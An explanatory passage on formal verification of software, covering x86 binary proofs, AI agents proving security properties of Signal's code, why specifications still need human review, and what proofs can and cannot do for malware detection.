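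The processor in that model uses the RISC-V design. x86 processors, which most servers and many personal computers use, are much more common but harder to model, as Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The companies Zellic and V12 have since published a proof that covers the behaviour of a complete x86 program running on Linux. Proofs about compiled code have the advantage that they hold even if the compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions, makes mistakes.

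A valid proof can also prove the wrong thing. In the experiment with coding agents, many programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. A model that makes the same mistake could state the wrong property and then correctly prove that the program has it. The proof checker would accept the proof because it doesn't check whether the property fits the program's purpose.

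People therefore still have to check the specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a proof checker verified. The result depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the desired properties and the processor's behaviour, and the checker cannot verify that those lines are right. People would have to review them, and although they are about 1/250 the length of the proof, they are still as long as several books.

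Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also think that the difficulty has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that expertise is still necessary, but their example supports them. An Anthropic engineer asked a model to describe some of the company's code formally, which exposed real flaws and led to 16 sets of corrections but did not establish that the rest of the code was correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified".

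If every customer of a security product runs the same program, one proof could rule out some failures in all the copies, just as one flaw would affect them all. A proof that a firewall handles any network traffic without misusing memory could prevent an attack like the Witty worm. A similar proof could in principle have caught the missing input that crashed 8.5 million computers running CrowdStrike's software, although the October project did not cover programs that run in the core of an operating system.

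Evasion is different because nobody has defined harmful behaviour exactly enough to prove that a detector recognises it. A program that encrypts every document on a computer may be ransomware or a backup tool, depending on who ran it and why. A proof can show that the detector computes its score as designed and never crashes, but the score may still be wrong about whether a program is harmful.

Proofs can still make some misses less harmful. If a document reader has been proven unable to run code hidden in a file, a malicious document that depends on running such code will fail even when the detector labels it harmless. The proof doesn't help when someone is tricked into running a malicious program, since the computer is then doing what its user asked.
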